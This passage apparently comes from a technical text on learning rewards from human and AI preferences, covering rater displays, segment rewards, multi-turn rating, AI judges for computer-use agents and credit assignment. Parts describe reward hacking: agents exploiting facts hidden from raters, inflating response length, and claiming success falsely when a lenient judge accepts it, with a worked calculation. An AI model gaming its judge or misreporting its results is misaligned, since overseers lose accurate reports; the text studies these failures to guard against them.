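2. For each fact, mark whether each display shows it clearly, gives a clue or leaves it out.
3. For each missing fact, imagine a bad run that would look good and a good run that would look bad. These correspond to deceptive inflation and overjustification.
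4. Collect pairs of clips from several stages of training. Have one group of raters judge them from the normal display and another group judge them with all available information.
5. Compare the groups' answers and find out which facts changed people's minds.
6. Try the cheapest remedy that reveals those facts, then test again with new clips.

For the delivery robot, the first two steps might produce this table:

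| Fact | Overhead video | Robot's log | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parcel reaches the door | Clear | Clear | Clear |
| The robot avoids the flowers | Clear, unless the robot blocks the view | Missing | Clear |
| The contents are unbroken | Missing | A clue, if the log records impacts | Clear when someone opens the parcel |
| The parcel stays dry | A clue from its position | Missing | Clear the next morning |

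Raters who see only the video would favor a fast robot even if it breaks glasses. The designer could add a warning for hard impacts with little effort, and open a sample of parcels to check whether the warning works. The designer could also compare parcel positions with the next day's complaints to learn which positions keep parcels dry, and then tell the raters.

Step 4 needs a baseline, because people also disagree when they see the same thing. Suppose two raters from each group judge the same 200 pairs. Raters in the same group disagree on 14% of pairs, while raters from different groups disagree on 25%. The missing information probably explains the extra 11 percentage points, since chance would typically produce a difference of about 4 points.

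The designer should also break this result down by stage of training. If the extra disagreement is 2 points for early clips and 20 for recent ones, the agent has probably learned to exploit something that the normal display hides. If full information nearly always lowers raters' opinion of the recent clips, the agent is making its work look better than it is. If it raises their opinion, raters are undervaluing good work, and the agent may start wasting effort on proving what it has done.

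## Language models and agents: rating responses, turns and long runs

A reward model for robots usually scores every step of a clip, while one for language models usually treats a whole response as a single action and gives it one score at the last token.

This set-up has two advantages. Raters judge whole responses, so the reward model doesn't have to infer how to divide their judgments among the parts. The network has also processed the whole response by the last token, so its score can reflect a mistake in the final line.

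A single score for a whole response doesn't show which parts were good or bad. Suppose a rater rejects a 12-sentence answer to a medical question because one sentence gives the wrong dose. The low score applies to all 12 sentences, and the reward model can learn that the other 11 were fine only from many other comparisons. A one-step episode also leaves out the rest of the conversation. Asking a user to clarify an unclear request may score lower than a confident guess, even if the question leads to a much better answer two turns later.

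### Scoring smaller pieces of text

The token is the smallest unit that can receive a score, but it is often only part of a word. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from one model's vocabulary, such as "Brit", "cod" and "redd", whose meaning depends on what follows. A reward model that reads from left to right has to score these tokens before it sees what follows. In the paper's examples, a token-level reward model gave high scores to a few letters in the middle of a word and kept giving high scores to a sentence that the response had already repeated.

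Yin and colleagues instead score short segments, each roughly a phrase. Their method works as follows:

1. Run each response through the language model as it was before preference training, and measure how uncertain the model is about each next token. The measure is the entropy of its predicted probabilities.
2. Start a new segment wherever the entropy exceeds 1.75. In "The oldest trees are bristlecone pines", the model may be unsure which tree comes next, so a segment starts at "bristlecone". The rest of the name is then easy to predict and stays in the same segment.
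3. Score each segment in the light of the text before it, and average the scores $r_t$ over all $T$ segments to get a score for the response, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t r_t$.
4. Put the averages for two responses into the Bradley–Terry formula and fit the network to raters' choices between whole responses. Nobody has to rate a segment.
5. Adjust each segment's score for its position $p$, which runs from near 0 at the start of a response to 1 at the end. The researchers estimate the typical score and its spread at each position, then subtract the first and divide by the second:

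$$r_t\leftarrow\frac{r_t-\text{Mean}(p)}{\text{Std}(p)},\qquad \text{Mean}(p)=w\log p+b$$

6. Share each segment's adjusted score equally among its tokens, and train the policy to maximise the total, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model.

The reward model learned from a public collection of about 700,000 comparisons. The researchers then tested three small language models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 requests on which a GPT-4 model judges whether each response beats a reference response. These are the win rates after a correction for length:

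| Unit that receives a reward | Phi3-mini | Phi3.1-mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 18.9% | 14.9% | 16.3% |
| Whole response | 27.1% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| Sentence | 25.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Token | 27.8% | 22.5% | 23.8% |
| Segment | 31.1% | 26.2% | 25.1% |

Segment rewards beat whole-response rewards by 4 to 7 percentage points and token rewards by 1 to 4. AI did all the judging, so human judges might find a smaller or larger difference. Smaller units didn't always help. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder requests, Phi3-mini won 27.2% of the time after training on token rewards and 31.3% after training on whole-response rewards.

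A designer also can't get segment scores simply by applying an ordinary reward model to unfinished text. When Yin and colleagues tried this with Phi3-mini, its win rate fell to 14.4%, lower than before training, and its average response shrank from 1,473 characters to 691. The reward model had learned to score complete responses, because raters had never compared unfinished ones.

Sentence rewards did worse than whole-response rewards in this test, perhaps because the method had to infer them from judgements of whole responses. Assmus and colleagues had sentences compared directly when they tried SP3O on text. They trained GPT-J, a 2021 language model, to continue provocative prompts without toxic language. At each training step, GPT-J wrote two continuations for each of eight prompts. Two whole-response methods, Online DPO and P3O, compared the two continuations of each prompt, which gave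 eight pairs. SP3O split all the continuations into sentences and paired the sentences at random. Detoxify, a program that scores toxicity from 0 to 1, rated the texts, and a text counted as preferred if it scored at least 0.05 lower than the other in its pair.

With continuations of up to 64 tokens, SP3O did better than Online DPO and about as well as P3O. With 128 and 256 tokens, SP3O reached low toxicity sooner, while the other two methods slowed down. Longer continuations gave SP3O more pairs, although all three methods used the same total amount of text. If sentences averaged 16 tokens, SP3O would have had about 32 pairs per training step at 64 tokens and 128 pairs at 256, while the other methods always had eight. Length mainly affected training speed, and each method's trade-off between toxicity and drift from the original model stayed about the same.

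Toxicity suits this approach because a rater can usually recognise a toxic sentence on its own, whereas a sentence from the middle of an argument may be good or bad only because of what comes before it.

Reasoning steps are the largest of these units, and *process reward models* score each step of a solution. As Yin and colleagues note, training one typically requires people to label every step, which is feasible in mathematics, where a step is usually right or wrong, but much harder in a summary or a chat. If a program can check the final answer, it can replace the human labels by finishing the solution many times from each step and counting the correct answers. If 8 in 10 attempts succeed from the third step but only 2 in 10 from the fourth, the fourth step is probably a mistake. According to *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on coding agents, this becomes impractical when runs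 are long, because each attempt must complete the rest of the run.

### Why responses get longer

Unlike clips of a robot, which are usually the same length, responses to a prompt usually differ in length. If raters favour longer responses even slightly, the reward model learns to do so too. Suppose they pick the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the longer one scores log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher, and the policy can earn this bonus on every prompt by writing more.

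AI judges have the same bias. Dubois and colleagues introduced AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate in 2024 to correct for it. Yin and colleagues report both the raw and the corrected rates, so their results give an idea of how much of an apparent improvement comes from length. These are the gains from ordinary whole-response training:

| Model | Average response, before and after | Growth | Gain in raw win rate | Gain after length correction |
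|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi3.1-mini | 1,271 to 1,542 characters | 21% | 4.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Phi3-mini | 1,473 to 2,164 characters | 47% | 14.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,221 to 2,218 characters | 82% | 11.5 points | 4.9 points |

The correction removed a larger share of the gain for models whose responses grew more, and over half of it for Llama-3-8B. Three models are too few to establish a rule. Some of the extra text was probably useful, so the correction may also remove a little real improvement.

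Segment rewards create their own length problem, because the reward model learns from average scores while the policy maximises the total. Adding a constant to every segment's score raises both responses' averages equally, whatever their lengths, so comparisons can't determine the constant. But the policy receives it once per segment, so it can change its total by writing more or fewer segments. The variable-horizon problem arises in the same way when a policy can change the number of moves it makes.

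Suppose a short answer has three segments that score 2, 1 and 0, and a longer answer adds two segments of padding that score 0.5 each. The padding lowers the average score from 1 to 0.8 but raises the total from 3 to 4. If a typical segment scores 1, subtracting 1 from each segment's score changes the totals to 0 for the short answer and −1 for the long one, so the padding now lowers the total.

The adjustment for position does this. Without any adjustment, Phi3-mini's corrected win rate was 19.6%, hardly better than before training, and its responses averaged 2,446 characters. With the adjustment for position, the win rate was 31.1% and responses averaged 2,257 characters. Subtracting one overall average from every segment gave a win rate of only 17.3%, so setting the zero point isn't enough. The adjustment also has to account for how typical scores vary between the beginning and end of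 a response.

How a segment's score is assigned to its tokens also affects response length. When the researchers put the whole score on one token, responses grew to 2,666 characters. When they repeated the full score on every token, responses shrank to 1,795. Both versions had length-corrected win rates of about 26%. But on Arena-Hard, where the researchers report no length correction, the version with the longest responses won 39.1% of the time, against 34.0% for the standard version.

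After training with segment rewards, Llama-3-8B wrote responses 85% longer than before, and slightly longer than with whole-response rewards. Yin and colleagues conclude that their segment method improves responses without exploiting length, which is fair in comparison with sentence rewards, since those produced the longest responses in their main test. Whichever unit they score, designers should track average length throughout training and compare it with the starting model's.

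### Rating a turn or a whole conversation

Responses in a conversation are harder to rate than a single response because the user's next message depends on what the model has just written. For example, a car dealer's high opening price can be part of a good bargaining strategy, even though it may seem like a mistake at first. To judge it, a rater has to see or imagine how the conversation continues.

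Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, compared three ways of rating. They trained a small language model to teach a simulated student, who might learn well from discussions and become anxious during lectures. The rater was Google's language model Gemini Ultra, which had instructions describing good teaching. For the three kinds of feedback, it compared:

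- two possible next turns, considering their likely effect on the conversation
- the same two turns, after a simulation had continued the conversation from each
- two complete conversations.

Training on complete conversations worked best. When all the methods used a reward model, a second AI judge preferred the teacher trained on complete conversations 60% of the time over one trained on single turns, and 59% of the time over one trained on simulated continuations. Gemini Ultra itself preferred it to the single-turn version 55% of the time for a model with 770 million parameters and 82% of the time for one with 3 billion. The better result for the larger model is encouraging, but no people took part, so the experiment tests how well each method matches Gemini Ultra's preferences.

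Surprisingly, showing the rater a continuation was no better than asking it to imagine one. The teacher trained on continuations won only 48.5% of its comparisons with the single-turn version. Shani and colleagues suggest that ratings based on continuations become biased as training changes the policy. For example, a question may deserve a low rating if the original teacher would have ignored the student's answer, but a high rating once the teacher has learned to use that answer.

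Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, had more success with continuations. For each candidate response, a simulated user and the model continue the conversation for up to $w$ more turns. The score for the response is the average, over several such simulations, of

$$S=\text{task success}-\min(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens},1)+\text{engagement}$$

A program or an AI judge measures task success against a known solution. The second term penalises conversations that take a long time to read, and an AI judge rates engagement from 0 to 1. In one example, a user asks for code that splits a text file into words. One response immediately supplies a program that wrongly removes common words such as "the". The other first asks which options the user wants. A rater looking only at helpfulness prefers the first response. If the score depends only on whether the code works, both get zero, because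 the first response's program is wrong and the second response has no program. Two turns later, the question has led to a correct program, so it scores much higher.

On a document-writing task, looking one to three turns ahead gave better results than any of the immediate rewards tested, and Wu and colleagues considered two turns the best compromise between performance and computation. Their best-known figures are relative, such as task performance improving by an average of 18.5% over the strongest baseline. In absolute terms, online training raised the share of mathematics problems solved from 12.5% to 16.5% and the share of code passing its tests from 11% to 13%.

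A study with 201 people provides stronger evidence. Each person wrote a document with one of three assistants, without knowing which. Of those who used the assistant trained by looking ahead, 57% rated their document as very good, compared with 39% of those who used the original model. The first group also finished 10.4% sooner on average. The participants evaluated the results but didn't supply any training preferences.

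On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16%. But the training also taught it to ask unnecessary questions. It answered 72% of clear questions directly, down from 90%, and some people complained that it asked for information they had already given.

The two studies may disagree about continuations because they used different baselines. Wu and colleagues compared looking ahead with immediate scores that ignored the rest of the conversation, whereas the single-turn rater in the teaching experiment already had instructions to consider it. If this explains the disagreement, simulating continuations helps most when raters would otherwise judge only the response in front of them. Simulation also requires a convincing simulated user, as did the hindsight experiments on shopping chatbots.

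### Marking progress and setbacks

Comparing whole conversations works best when both have the same goal. In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues at DeepMind studied an agent in a simulated house. People gave it instructions or asked it questions in five-minute episodes. One person might want a toilet roll put in the bath and another a row of yellow fruit, so asking which episode went better would have made little sense.

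The researchers instead asked raters to watch one episode and mark the moments when the agent made progress or suffered a setback. Raters marked picking up the toilet roll as positive and dropping it on the floor as negative. They made about 14 marks per episode and 5.1 million in total, covering about 30,000 hours of interaction.

Each mark becomes a comparison between two moments of the same episode. If a positive mark lies between an earlier moment $t_1$ and a later one $t_2$, the rater is assumed to prefer the situation at $t_2$. The reward model gives each moment a utility $U$, based on everything that has happened so far, and predicts the preference with the familiar formula:

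$$P(t_2\succ t_1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(U(t_2)-U(t_1))}}$$

The training data leaves out pairs of moments with both positive and negative marks between them. The reward for each step is the change in utility, $U(t+1)-U(t)$. Suppose the utility is 0.2 before the agent picks up the toilet roll, 1.2 while it holds the roll and 0.5 after it drops the roll. The reward is then 1.0 for picking it up and $-0.7$ for dropping it.

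These rewards add up to the final utility minus the starting utility, so a constant added to every utility cancels out, unlike a constant added to every reward. The agent also can't earn much by repeatedly picking up and dropping the roll if the network gives the roll on the floor about the same utility each time.

The agent first learned to imitate people. Further training on the learned reward then roughly doubled its success at placing one object next to another. This training helped more with moving objects than with answering questions. In live sessions, people judged 89% of the agent's interactions successful, which was 93% of the rate for human players in the same role. The evidence is unusually good because people provided both the training feedback and the final judgements.

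Abramson and colleagues acknowledge that the method could make an agent short-sighted. All marks count equally, and raters may mark down a necessary step because it looks like a setback. For example, an agent has to take a pile apart to reach a box at the bottom. If raters usually mark this as a mistake, the agent may avoid it even when it is the only way to get the box. Rating the whole episode would avoid this problem, but would yield only one answer per episode instead of about 14 marks.

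### AI judges for long computer runs

The work of a computer-using agent, which operates websites and programs on a person's behalf, is much harder to review than five minutes of video. A run can include a hundred screenshots, each with an action and the agent's reasoning. To build the *OSReward* test set, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had three people label every run independently and two senior reviewers settle the disagreements. The final set contains 1,019 runs and took about 800 hours of work, or 47 minutes per run. Few projects could have people spend that long on each of the millions of runs used in training, so AI models do most of the judging.

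An AI judge can rate a run without reading all of it. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of condensing a run, using 1,302 web runs that experts had labelled. Two experts who labelled the same runs agreed on success 89.3% of the time. The table gives each judge's *precision*, the share of runs it accepted that had really succeeded, and its *recall*, the share of successful runs it accepted.

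| What the judge saw | Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning and actions | GPT-4o mini | 60.7% | 73.9% |
| The same, plus the final screenshot | GPT-4o mini | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| The same, plus the final page as structured text | GPT-4o mini | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| The same, plus both | GPT-4o mini | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Reasoning, actions and the final page as text | Llama 3.3 70B | 67.7% | 79.0% |
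| An AI-written summary of changes between pages | Llama 3.3 70B | 52.5% | 82.4% |

Judging from the summary worked much worse than judging from the actions and final page, even though the same model did both. The instructions and rating scales also differed, so the summary may not be the only cause. Still, a summary can omit a detail that decides whether a task succeeded, and the judge can't recover it.

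Seeing the final page raised GPT-4o mini's precision by no more than 4 points, which suggests that the judge relied heavily on the agent's own account. The errors that Lù and colleagues describe support this. The AI judge accepted a run in which an agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded, and another in which the agent put a box of cereal in the shopping basket but never bought it.

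No judge in this test exceeded 70% precision, so if the judges had been used to select good runs for training, at least three in ten of the selected runs would have been failures. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones make the same kind of mistake. Sun and colleagues tested 27 judges in 2026 and found that they accepted false claims of success far more often than they rejected real successes. On 284 especially hard runs, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average was 52%. Many of these runs had also divided the human annotators, so the figures are a poor guide to ordinary cases. On the full set, the leading models did adequately but cost too much for large-scale training. The researchers therefore trained two smaller judges, which came closest to the accuracy of the leading models at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the cost.

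Training with a lenient judge can teach an agent to claim success when it has failed. Suppose an agent completes 40% of its tasks. If it admits its failures, its average reward is 0.40. If it always claims success and the judge accepts 45% of the false claims, the average rises to 0.67. If the judge accepts 5% of them, the average rises only to 0.43.

Selecting the right moments for the judge seems to help more than shortening the run. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built a judge called the Universal Verifier, which works roughly like this:

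1. Write a list of separate criteria from the task alone, before seeing the run. A model that has already seen the run tends to write criteria that fit what the agent did.
2. Score every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, and keep the most relevant few for each.
3. Award points for each criterion, trusting the screenshots over the agent's claims.
4. Look separately for harmful extras, such as a warranty that nobody asked for.
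5. Decide whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

For a 100-step run with five criteria, the second stage requires about 500 relevance scores, which is tedious for a person but easy for a program. This scoring can find an error message that appeared only once, halfway through the run. A judge that sees only the last few screenshots would miss the message, and one that sees all of them at once may overlook it.

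The process score is the agent's points from the third step divided by the points available. Suppose a user wants a kettle delivered by Friday. If the agent chooses a suitable kettle (4 points out of 4), ignores the delivery date (0 out of 3) and completes the order (3 out of 3), its process score is 0.7, but the outcome is a failure. If a login page blocks an agent that has done everything right, the process score is 1, but the outcome is still a failure. Training only on outcomes would penalise the agent for the login page, while training only on process scores could reward runs that leave the user with nothing.

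Rosset and colleagues report that their verifier agreed with people as often as people agreed with one another, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.7. It accepted between 1% and 8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% and 45% for two earlier judges. The earlier judges used older models in their standard form, so some of the improvement may not come from the verifier's design. The researchers also refined the verifier over 32 experiments by checking it against human labels, so it may agree less well with people on new kinds of task. Their results are still the best evidence so far that an AI judge can handle long runs, at least on the web.

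Even a complete log may not show whether a file was saved or an email sent. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) therefore describes a judge that can use the computer after the run, for instance to open the file.

### When a program can check the result

For some tasks, nobody has to judge the run. When an agent tries to fix a bug in a program, the project's own tests can often show whether the fix works, and developers now commonly use the test results as the main reward for coding agents. The reward then depends on what the code does, so the agent gets no reward for falsely reporting success.

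Such checks still miss many successful runs. On the web tasks in AgentRewardBench, the official rules had a precision of 83.8%, better than any AI judge, but a recall of only 55.9%. One rule rejected the correct name of a national park because the agent had put it in a full sentence. These errors can change which agent looks best. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-VL had a higher success rate than GPT-4o under the rules (29.5% vs. 25.6%), but a lower one when experts judged the runs (33.3% vs. 42.3%).

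An agent trained on a programmed check can also learn too narrowly. Abramson and colleagues trained some agents on exact, programmed rewards for six simple household tasks. These agents did well on those tasks but poorly when people gave them instructions in their own words. Agents trained on human marks followed such instructions much better.

A clean repair and a clumsy one can both pass the tests, so *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) combines tests with preferences. The coding agent attempts each task several times and then compares its own runs. These comparisons can influence how the agent works, but they adjust the reward from the tests only within limits that keep every passing run above every failing one. For example, if a pass is worth 1, a failure 0 and the adjustment at most 0.4 either way, the worst passing run gets 0.6 and the best failing run 0.4. No person checks the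 comparisons, so the agent may simply reinforce its own habits.

Running tests also takes time, and many tasks have no tests. *SWE-RM* (2025) presents a reward model that judges coding runs without running tests. Other models try to predict the final test result partway through a run, which would give earlier feedback. But *Before the Rollout Ends* reports that such predictors can be sensitive to changes in the agent or in the software that connects it to its tools. Since training keeps changing the agent, the predictors' accuracy needs repeated checking.

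Preferences are still needed where success depends on taste or on what a user meant, as with a report or a slide design. They are also needed for old recordings, because the state in which the agent left the computer no longer exists for a program to inspect.

Unwanted side effects are even harder to catch. Nobody can list in advance everything an agent might needlessly buy, delete or send, so tests and prepared criteria will miss some of them. AI judges are also unreliable here. In AgentRewardBench, experts agreed with only about 7% of GPT-4o mini's reports of side effects. Rosset and colleagues' separate search for side effects is a sensible response, but I would still have a person read the parts of the log that cover actions that can't be undone.

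## From judgements of clips to rewards for single steps

Raters compare whole segments, but the policy usually trains on the reward model's score for each step. The reward model can predict every comparison correctly by getting each segment's total score right, even if its scores for individual steps train the policy towards the wrong behaviour. Avoiding this requires *credit assignment*, or working out which steps were responsible for a segment's rating.

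### Same totals, different behaviour

Suppose a rater compares two clips of five moves. In clip A, the delivery robot moves forward, sidesteps the flower bed and moves forward three more times. In clip B, it goes straight on and tramples the flowers on its second move. The rater picks clip A. Here are two sets of scores that the reward model might learn:

| | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward on paving | 1 | 0.5 |
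| Sidestep | 0 | 2 |
| Forward into the flowers | −1 | 1 |
| Total for clip A | 4 | 4 |
| Total for clip B | 3 | 3 |

Both sets predict that the rater prefers clip A 73% of the time, and both have a loss of 0.31 on this answer. Now train one policy on each set, in a courtyard so long that a ten-move episode ends before the robot reaches the door:

| Behaviour | Set 1 | Set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nine moves forward and one sidestep round the flowers | 9 | 6.5 |
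| Nine moves forward and one through the flowers | 8 | 5.5 |
| Ten steps from side to side | 0 | 20 |

The policy trained on Set 1 walks towards the door and avoids the flowers. The policy trained on Set 2 steps from side to side for the whole episode. Both sets are consistent with the rater's answer, which implied only that the detour is better than trampling the flowers.

### What narrows the choice

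Comparisons with clips that combine the moves differently can tell the two sets apart. In clip C, the robot steps sideways and back again, and moves forward only three times. Set 1 gives this clip 3 points and predicts that raters prefer clip A to it 73% of the time, while set 2 gives it 5.5 points and predicts 18%. If raters prefer A to B and A to C 73% of the time each, a sidestep must score 1 more than trampling, and a forward move 1 more than a sidestep. The rewards are then known except for a constant that could be added to all of them.

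This works because the same moves recur in all three clips. Each answer raises the score of every step in the winning clip and lowers the score of every step in the losing clip by the same amount. The four forward moves in clip A cancel the four in clip B, so the first answer changes only the scores for sidestepping and trampling. If the network treated every square as unique, nothing would cancel, and all five steps in clip A would gain equally.

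Overlapping clips also help to work out the rewards for single steps. Moves 1 to 5 and moves 2 to 6 of a rollout share four moves, so their totals differ only by the score of move 6 minus the score of move 1. Networks also tend to give similar states similar scores, so evidence about one square also affects the score of the next.

Regularisation, such as a penalty on large scores, picks one of the solutions that fit, but not necessarily the right one. Suppose every step has its own score and the answers imply that clip A is worth 1 more than clip B. The smallest scores that fit are 0.1 for each step in clip A and −0.1 for each step in clip B, so the sidestep gets no more credit than the moves around it.

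None of this helps much with an event that appears in only one or two clips, or with two events that always occur together. If the robot always slows down just before it drops its parcel, the reward model could give the low score to the slowing rather than the drop. A policy trained on those scores might learn to stop slowing down but still drop parcels.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained an ordinary reward model on a simulated task in which a robot arm puts a lid on a box. The model's scores hardly varied within a clip, although the true reward did vary. On a task where the arm unplugs a peg, over 40% of steps had a true reward close to zero, but the model scored most steps near the middle of the range.

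They blame the loss function, which they say stops separating two clips once the preferred one has the higher total predicted reward. But the gradient only shrinks as the difference between the totals grows, from 0.5 when they are equal to 0.27 when the preferred clip leads by 1 and 0.05 when it leads by 3. A better explanation seems to be that the loss pushes the predicted reward of every step in a clip by the same amount.

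### Updating the policy with whole segments

Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, avoid using the step scores on their own. Their method learns from a fixed set of recordings:

1. Train a network on the comparisons to give each step an advantage, and add these up to get a total $A(\tau)$ for each segment $\tau$. This is the regret model with learned advantages.
2. Give each segment the weight $w(\tau)=e^{A(\tau)/\lambda}$.
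3. Train the policy to imitate the recorded actions, with every action in a segment counting equally. The policy maximises

$$\sum_{\tau}w(\tau)\sum_{t\in\tau}\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Taranovic and colleagues derive the exponential weights by looking for the mix of segments that has the highest average advantage while staying within a set distance of the recorded mix. The solution multiplies each segment's share of the recorded mix by $e^{A(\tau)/\lambda}$, and the policy then imitates the reweighted mix.

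With $\lambda=1$, clips A and B get weights of 54.6 and 20.1 under both sets of scores, so each move in clip A counts 2.7 times as much as one in clip B. If the weights came from single steps, trampling would get a weight of 2.7 under Set 2, and a forward move only 1.6. Bad scores can still distort the weights in PAWS. If the recordings include clip C and no rater has compared anything like it, the whole clip would get a weight of 245 under Set 2.

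A small $\lambda$ makes the policy copy a few top-rated segments, while a large one makes it copy good and bad segments alike. The researchers set $\lambda$ using the *effective sample size*, which they get by adding up the segments' weights, squaring the total and dividing by the sum of the squared weights. Four segments with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4, but weights of 4, 1, 1 and 1 reduce it to about 2.6. On the robot-arm tasks, they chose $\lambda$ so that the effective sample size was 10% of the data.

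They tested PAWS on ten tasks from Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. The recordings for each task came in equal parts from four policies, ranging from poor to expert, and the segments were 64 steps long. A program chose the preferred segment according to how likely the expert policy was to take the same actions. The table gives average success rates over ten training runs per task. "Step updates" use the same learned advantages as PAWS, but weight each action by its own score:

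| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the recordings | 46% | 57% |
| Contrastive preference learning | 43% | 68% |
| Preference Transformer | 50% | 74% |
| Step updates, simple network | 40% | 67% |
| Step updates, transformer | 44% | 63% |
| PAWS, simple network | 51% | 78% |
| PAWS, transformer | 52% | 78% |

With 50 comparisons, step updates did worse than plain imitation, so unreliable step scores can be worse than none. With 500, segment updates gained 11 to 15 percentage points over step updates. Their lead over Preference Transformer, which also trains the policy on step rewards, was only about 5 points, so a better step-based method can recover much of the loss. All the figures are each run's best smoothed result, and someone without a true measure of success couldn't tell when in training that occurred.

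A further test varied only the update. The researchers trained the transformer once on 500 comparisons of 64-step segments, then cut the segments into shorter pieces for training the policy:

| Steps per update segment | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 64 | 78.2% |
| 32 | 75.8% |
| 16 | 69.9% |
| 8 | 64.3% |

At 8 steps, almost all of the advantage over single-step updates had disappeared. In another experiment, the researchers also varied the length of the segments that the simulated rater compared. Single-step updates got much worse as segments grew from 1 step to about 16 and stayed poor after that, while segment updates declined much less. Judging the same segments many more times did not solve the problem at 64 steps, where the advantage network had learned from 10,000 comparisons among 1,000 segments.

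Taranovic and colleagues also checked whether the trained policies favoured the same actions in a segment as the expert. They ranked the actions by how likely each policy was to take them and calculated the rank correlation with the expert's ranking (1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones). The correlation averaged 0.22 after segment updates and 0.05 after step updates. Even 0.22 is weak, and both correlations were negative on the lever-pulling task. PAWS seems to work mainly by not training the policy on inaccurate step scores, and much less by identifying the steps that mattered.

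The simulated rater judged by something close to regret, as PAWS assumes, so a test with people was important. Ten people who were not authors each compared 50 pairs on two of the tasks, with no option to call a tie. Each person's answers trained one policy per method:

| Method | Press a button | Open a door |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the recordings | 44.7% | 73.6% |
| Preference Transformer | 55.2% | 76.9% |
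| PAWS, simple network | 56.2% | 86.0% |
| PAWS, transformer | 57.2% | 82.2% |

The door result is encouraging, but on the button task PAWS did only slightly better than Preference Transformer. The researchers did not run their own step updates on the human answers, so only the simulated experiments isolate the benefit of using whole segments.

Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that one weight per segment suits behaviour of even quality. Their recordings were even in this way, because each came from a single policy that was good or bad throughout. If a robot carrying a parcel walks well for 63 steps and then drops it, PAWS gives all 64 actions the same low weight. The researchers expect single-step weights to do better when good and bad actions alternate at random, as in some earlier test sets made by adding noise to an expert's actions.

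### Finding the steps that mattered

Mixed clips need some other source of information about which steps were decisive. Preference Transformer learns its weights from the comparisons alone, which also leaves the split between a step's weight and its reward ambiguous. A weight of 0.2 on a reward of 5 adds as much to a clip's total as a weight of 0.5 on a reward of 2, but Kim and colleagues train the policy on the reward without the weight. In Gao and colleagues' tests, the method's scores varied more than an ordinary reward model's but still differed substantially from the true reward. It averaged 39% success over eight Meta-World tasks with 200 simulated comparisons, slightly below the ordinary model's 42%. It had strong results in the PAWS experiments, so its benefit probably depends on the data.

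Gao and colleagues take their weights from one expert demonstration. For each step $t$ of a clip, their program finds the most similar step in the demonstration and measures the distance $d_t$ between them. The weight is

$$w_t=\frac{e^{-d_t/\kappa}}{\sum_{j}e^{-d_j/\kappa}}$$

where $\kappa$ controls how sharply the weights favour expert-like steps. The Bradley–Terry formula then uses the weighted sum of the step scores. With 200 comparisons, this raised average success on the eight tasks from 42% to 69%. In a small test with 200 human answers per task, it reached 56% on closing the box and 70% on sweeping an object into a hole, against 19% and 39% for Preference Transformer.

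This method may give the largest mistakes the least weight. Suppose four moves in a clip are at a distance of 0.1 from the demonstration and the fifth, which drops a parcel, is at 1.5. With $\kappa=0.7$, the value that worked best in their tests, each good move gets 24% of the weight and the drop gets 3%. If a rater rejected the clip because of the drop, the reward model would learn little about drops from that judgement.

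Another approach keeps the ordinary sum but adds a second training objective. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, train a transformer to predict the next state from the preceding states and actions. Its attention weights show which earlier steps it relied on most, and the method assumes that raters found the same steps important. If a clip's predicted total is $\hat R$ and step $t$ has attention weight $\alpha_t$, the target for that step's score is $\alpha_t\hat R$. The combined loss is

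$$\text{preference loss}+c\sum_t\big(\hat r_t-\alpha_t\hat R\big)^2$$

where $c$ sets the strength of the second objective.

For a clip with a total of 4 and attention weights of 0.1, 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the targets are 0.4, 2.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. On six robot-arm tasks with simulated raters, the method achieved 66% of the success of an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over training. PEBBLE, the method it builds on, achieved 56%. Spreading each total evenly over the steps worked about as well as PEBBLE, so the gain depended on the attention weights. The agent learned nothing when training used only the second objective.

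Because attention weights are never negative, every target has the same sign as the clip's total. If a good clip contains one dropped parcel and the transformer attends mostly to the drop, the second objective raises the score for dropping parcels. The preference loss may correct this, but only if other comparisons show that drops are bad.

Gao and colleagues tried a similar objective with their own demonstration-based weights. On a sweeping task with 200 comparisons, this approach succeeded 37% of the time, compared with 75% when they put the same weights directly into the sum. They suspect that the two objectives conflict. The experiment didn't use attention weights, so it is only indirect evidence against Verma and Metcalf's method.

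*CLIFT* (2026) uses an AI model that understands images to propose a reward for every frame of a robot's run. It keeps the proposals that are consistent with human comparisons and trains a reward model on them. People therefore check the total rewards but rely on the AI model to divide each total into steps. The AI model is instructed to ignore the order of the frames, so it may miss faults that are visible only in the movement.

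### Asking about single steps as well

A rater can also compare two actions directly, such as sidestepping and going straight on from the same square. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a loss that accepts both these answers and comparisons of whole runs. It has no reward model. For two actions $a$ and $b$ in state $s$, the policy's own probabilities predict the answer:

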